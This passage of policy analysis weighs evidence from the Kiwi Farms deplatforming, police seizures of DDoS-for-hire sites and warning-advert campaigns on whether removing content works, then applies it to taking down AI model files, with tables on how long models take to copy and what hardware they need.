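*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studies Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment. In August 2022 its members targeted a Canadian trans activist, who started a campaign to get technology companies to drop the site. Cloudflare, which had protected the forum from attacks, dropped it on 3 September. Hosting firms and several of the networks that carry the internet's long-distance traffic then did the same. The forum went completely offline for about a week in September and another in October, and was stable again from 30 October.

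The study used 10.1 million posts from the forum's whole history, 525,000 messages from its chat channels, posts on a rival forum, and estimates of web traffic. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold just after Cloudflare acted, and visits doubled for a day. Users moved to the chat channels while the forum was down and returned when it reopened. The rival gained no significant activity. By the end of 2022, posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. Around 87 per cent of casual users had left, but half of the core members had stayed.

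The campaign's supporters lost interest within weeks, while the forum's owner kept working to bring it back. The study concludes that such pressure is unlikely to succeed unless the authorities can stop the people who maintain the site. A model file is in one respect harder to stop than a forum, because it needs no maintenance and a forgotten copy still works. But a person who re-uploads one usually has less reason to persist than an owner defending a forum.

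Police have repeatedly seized websites that sell attacks which overwhelm a target with traffic. The FBI closed 15 of them in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic at an internet exchange and two internet providers, and found that attacks fell only temporarily. One site was soon running at a new address.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a larger operation that began in December 2022. Working with the police, the researchers redirected visitors from the seized addresses to their own page, which recorded 20.7 million requests. They also compared four separate sets of attack records, allowing for seasonal changes.

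| Removal | What came back | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 or more Civitai models, 2025 | Over 5,000 on one hub within about two months | Not measured |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | The whole forum, within two months | Activity and traffic, by about half |
| 48 attack sites, December 2022 | 25 sites, typically after 19 hours | Visits, by 80 to 90%; attacks worldwide, by 20 to 40% for up to six weeks |
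| 11 attack sites, May 2023 | All 11, typically after 42 hours | Attacks, very little |

The revived sites got far fewer visitors, but attacks recovered within six weeks, apparently because new sites opened or customers found other methods. The first drop may also have been partly seasonal, since attacks often fall around Christmas. The second round of seizures had little effect, perhaps because the operators who had survived the first were more committed.

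In 2017 and 2018 Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper method, spending a few thousand pounds on search advertisements that told people looking for these services that attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while those on other countries rose, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. A hub can similarly leave a warning at a removed model's address, where people looking for the model will see it.

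### Friction and the size of the files

These results suggest that removing a model mostly cuts off its casual users. Three-quarters of the visitors to the seized attack sites went to only one of them. Someone who searches Hugging Face for a celebrity's name will not find a file called "Test model", even if it is the one they want. If harm rises with the number of users, as it does with fake nude pictures, a removal that halves use is worthwhile even if the file exists forever. The benefit lasts only as long as users have no similar model to switch to.

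The size of large models also makes them slow to copy. The next table shows how long it takes to copy a model over a home connection that downloads at 100 megabits a second and uploads at 20. Compressed versions use about half a byte per weight, while full-size versions use two bytes.

| Model | File size | Time to download | Time to upload again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, compressed | 4 GB | 5 minutes | 27 minutes |
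| 8 billion weights, full size | 16 GB | 21 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Galactica, 120 billion weights, full size | 240 GB | 5 hours | 27 hours |
| GLM-5.2, 753 billion weights, compressed | 377 GB | 8 hours | 42 hours |
| GLM-5.2, full size | 1,506 GB | 33 hours | 7 days |

If a hub removed a model as big as GLM-5.2 within a day of release, someone downloading the full-size version at home would not have finished, but anyone renting a machine in a data centre could download it in well under an hour. People who rent such machines are also more likely to be able to use the model, because even the compressed version needs at least five Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 GB of memory, to run at a useful speed. So a model's size does more to stop hobbyists from spreading it than to stop companies and governments. Size also makes it more useful to put pressure on companies that sell access, since many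 people will reach the largest models only through a paid service.

This brake works poorly on most refusal-stripped models. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on many laptops. A model can also be dangerous without being enormous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's own tests, in which gpt-oss-120b scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model at the time on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a model with 120 billion weights takes up about 60 GB and fits on one H100 GPU.

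A small group trying to make a weapon could rent that chip for a few dollars an hour and would need only one surviving copy of the model. Removing the model's page would stop the group only if it had not yet downloaded the file and did not look for another copy.
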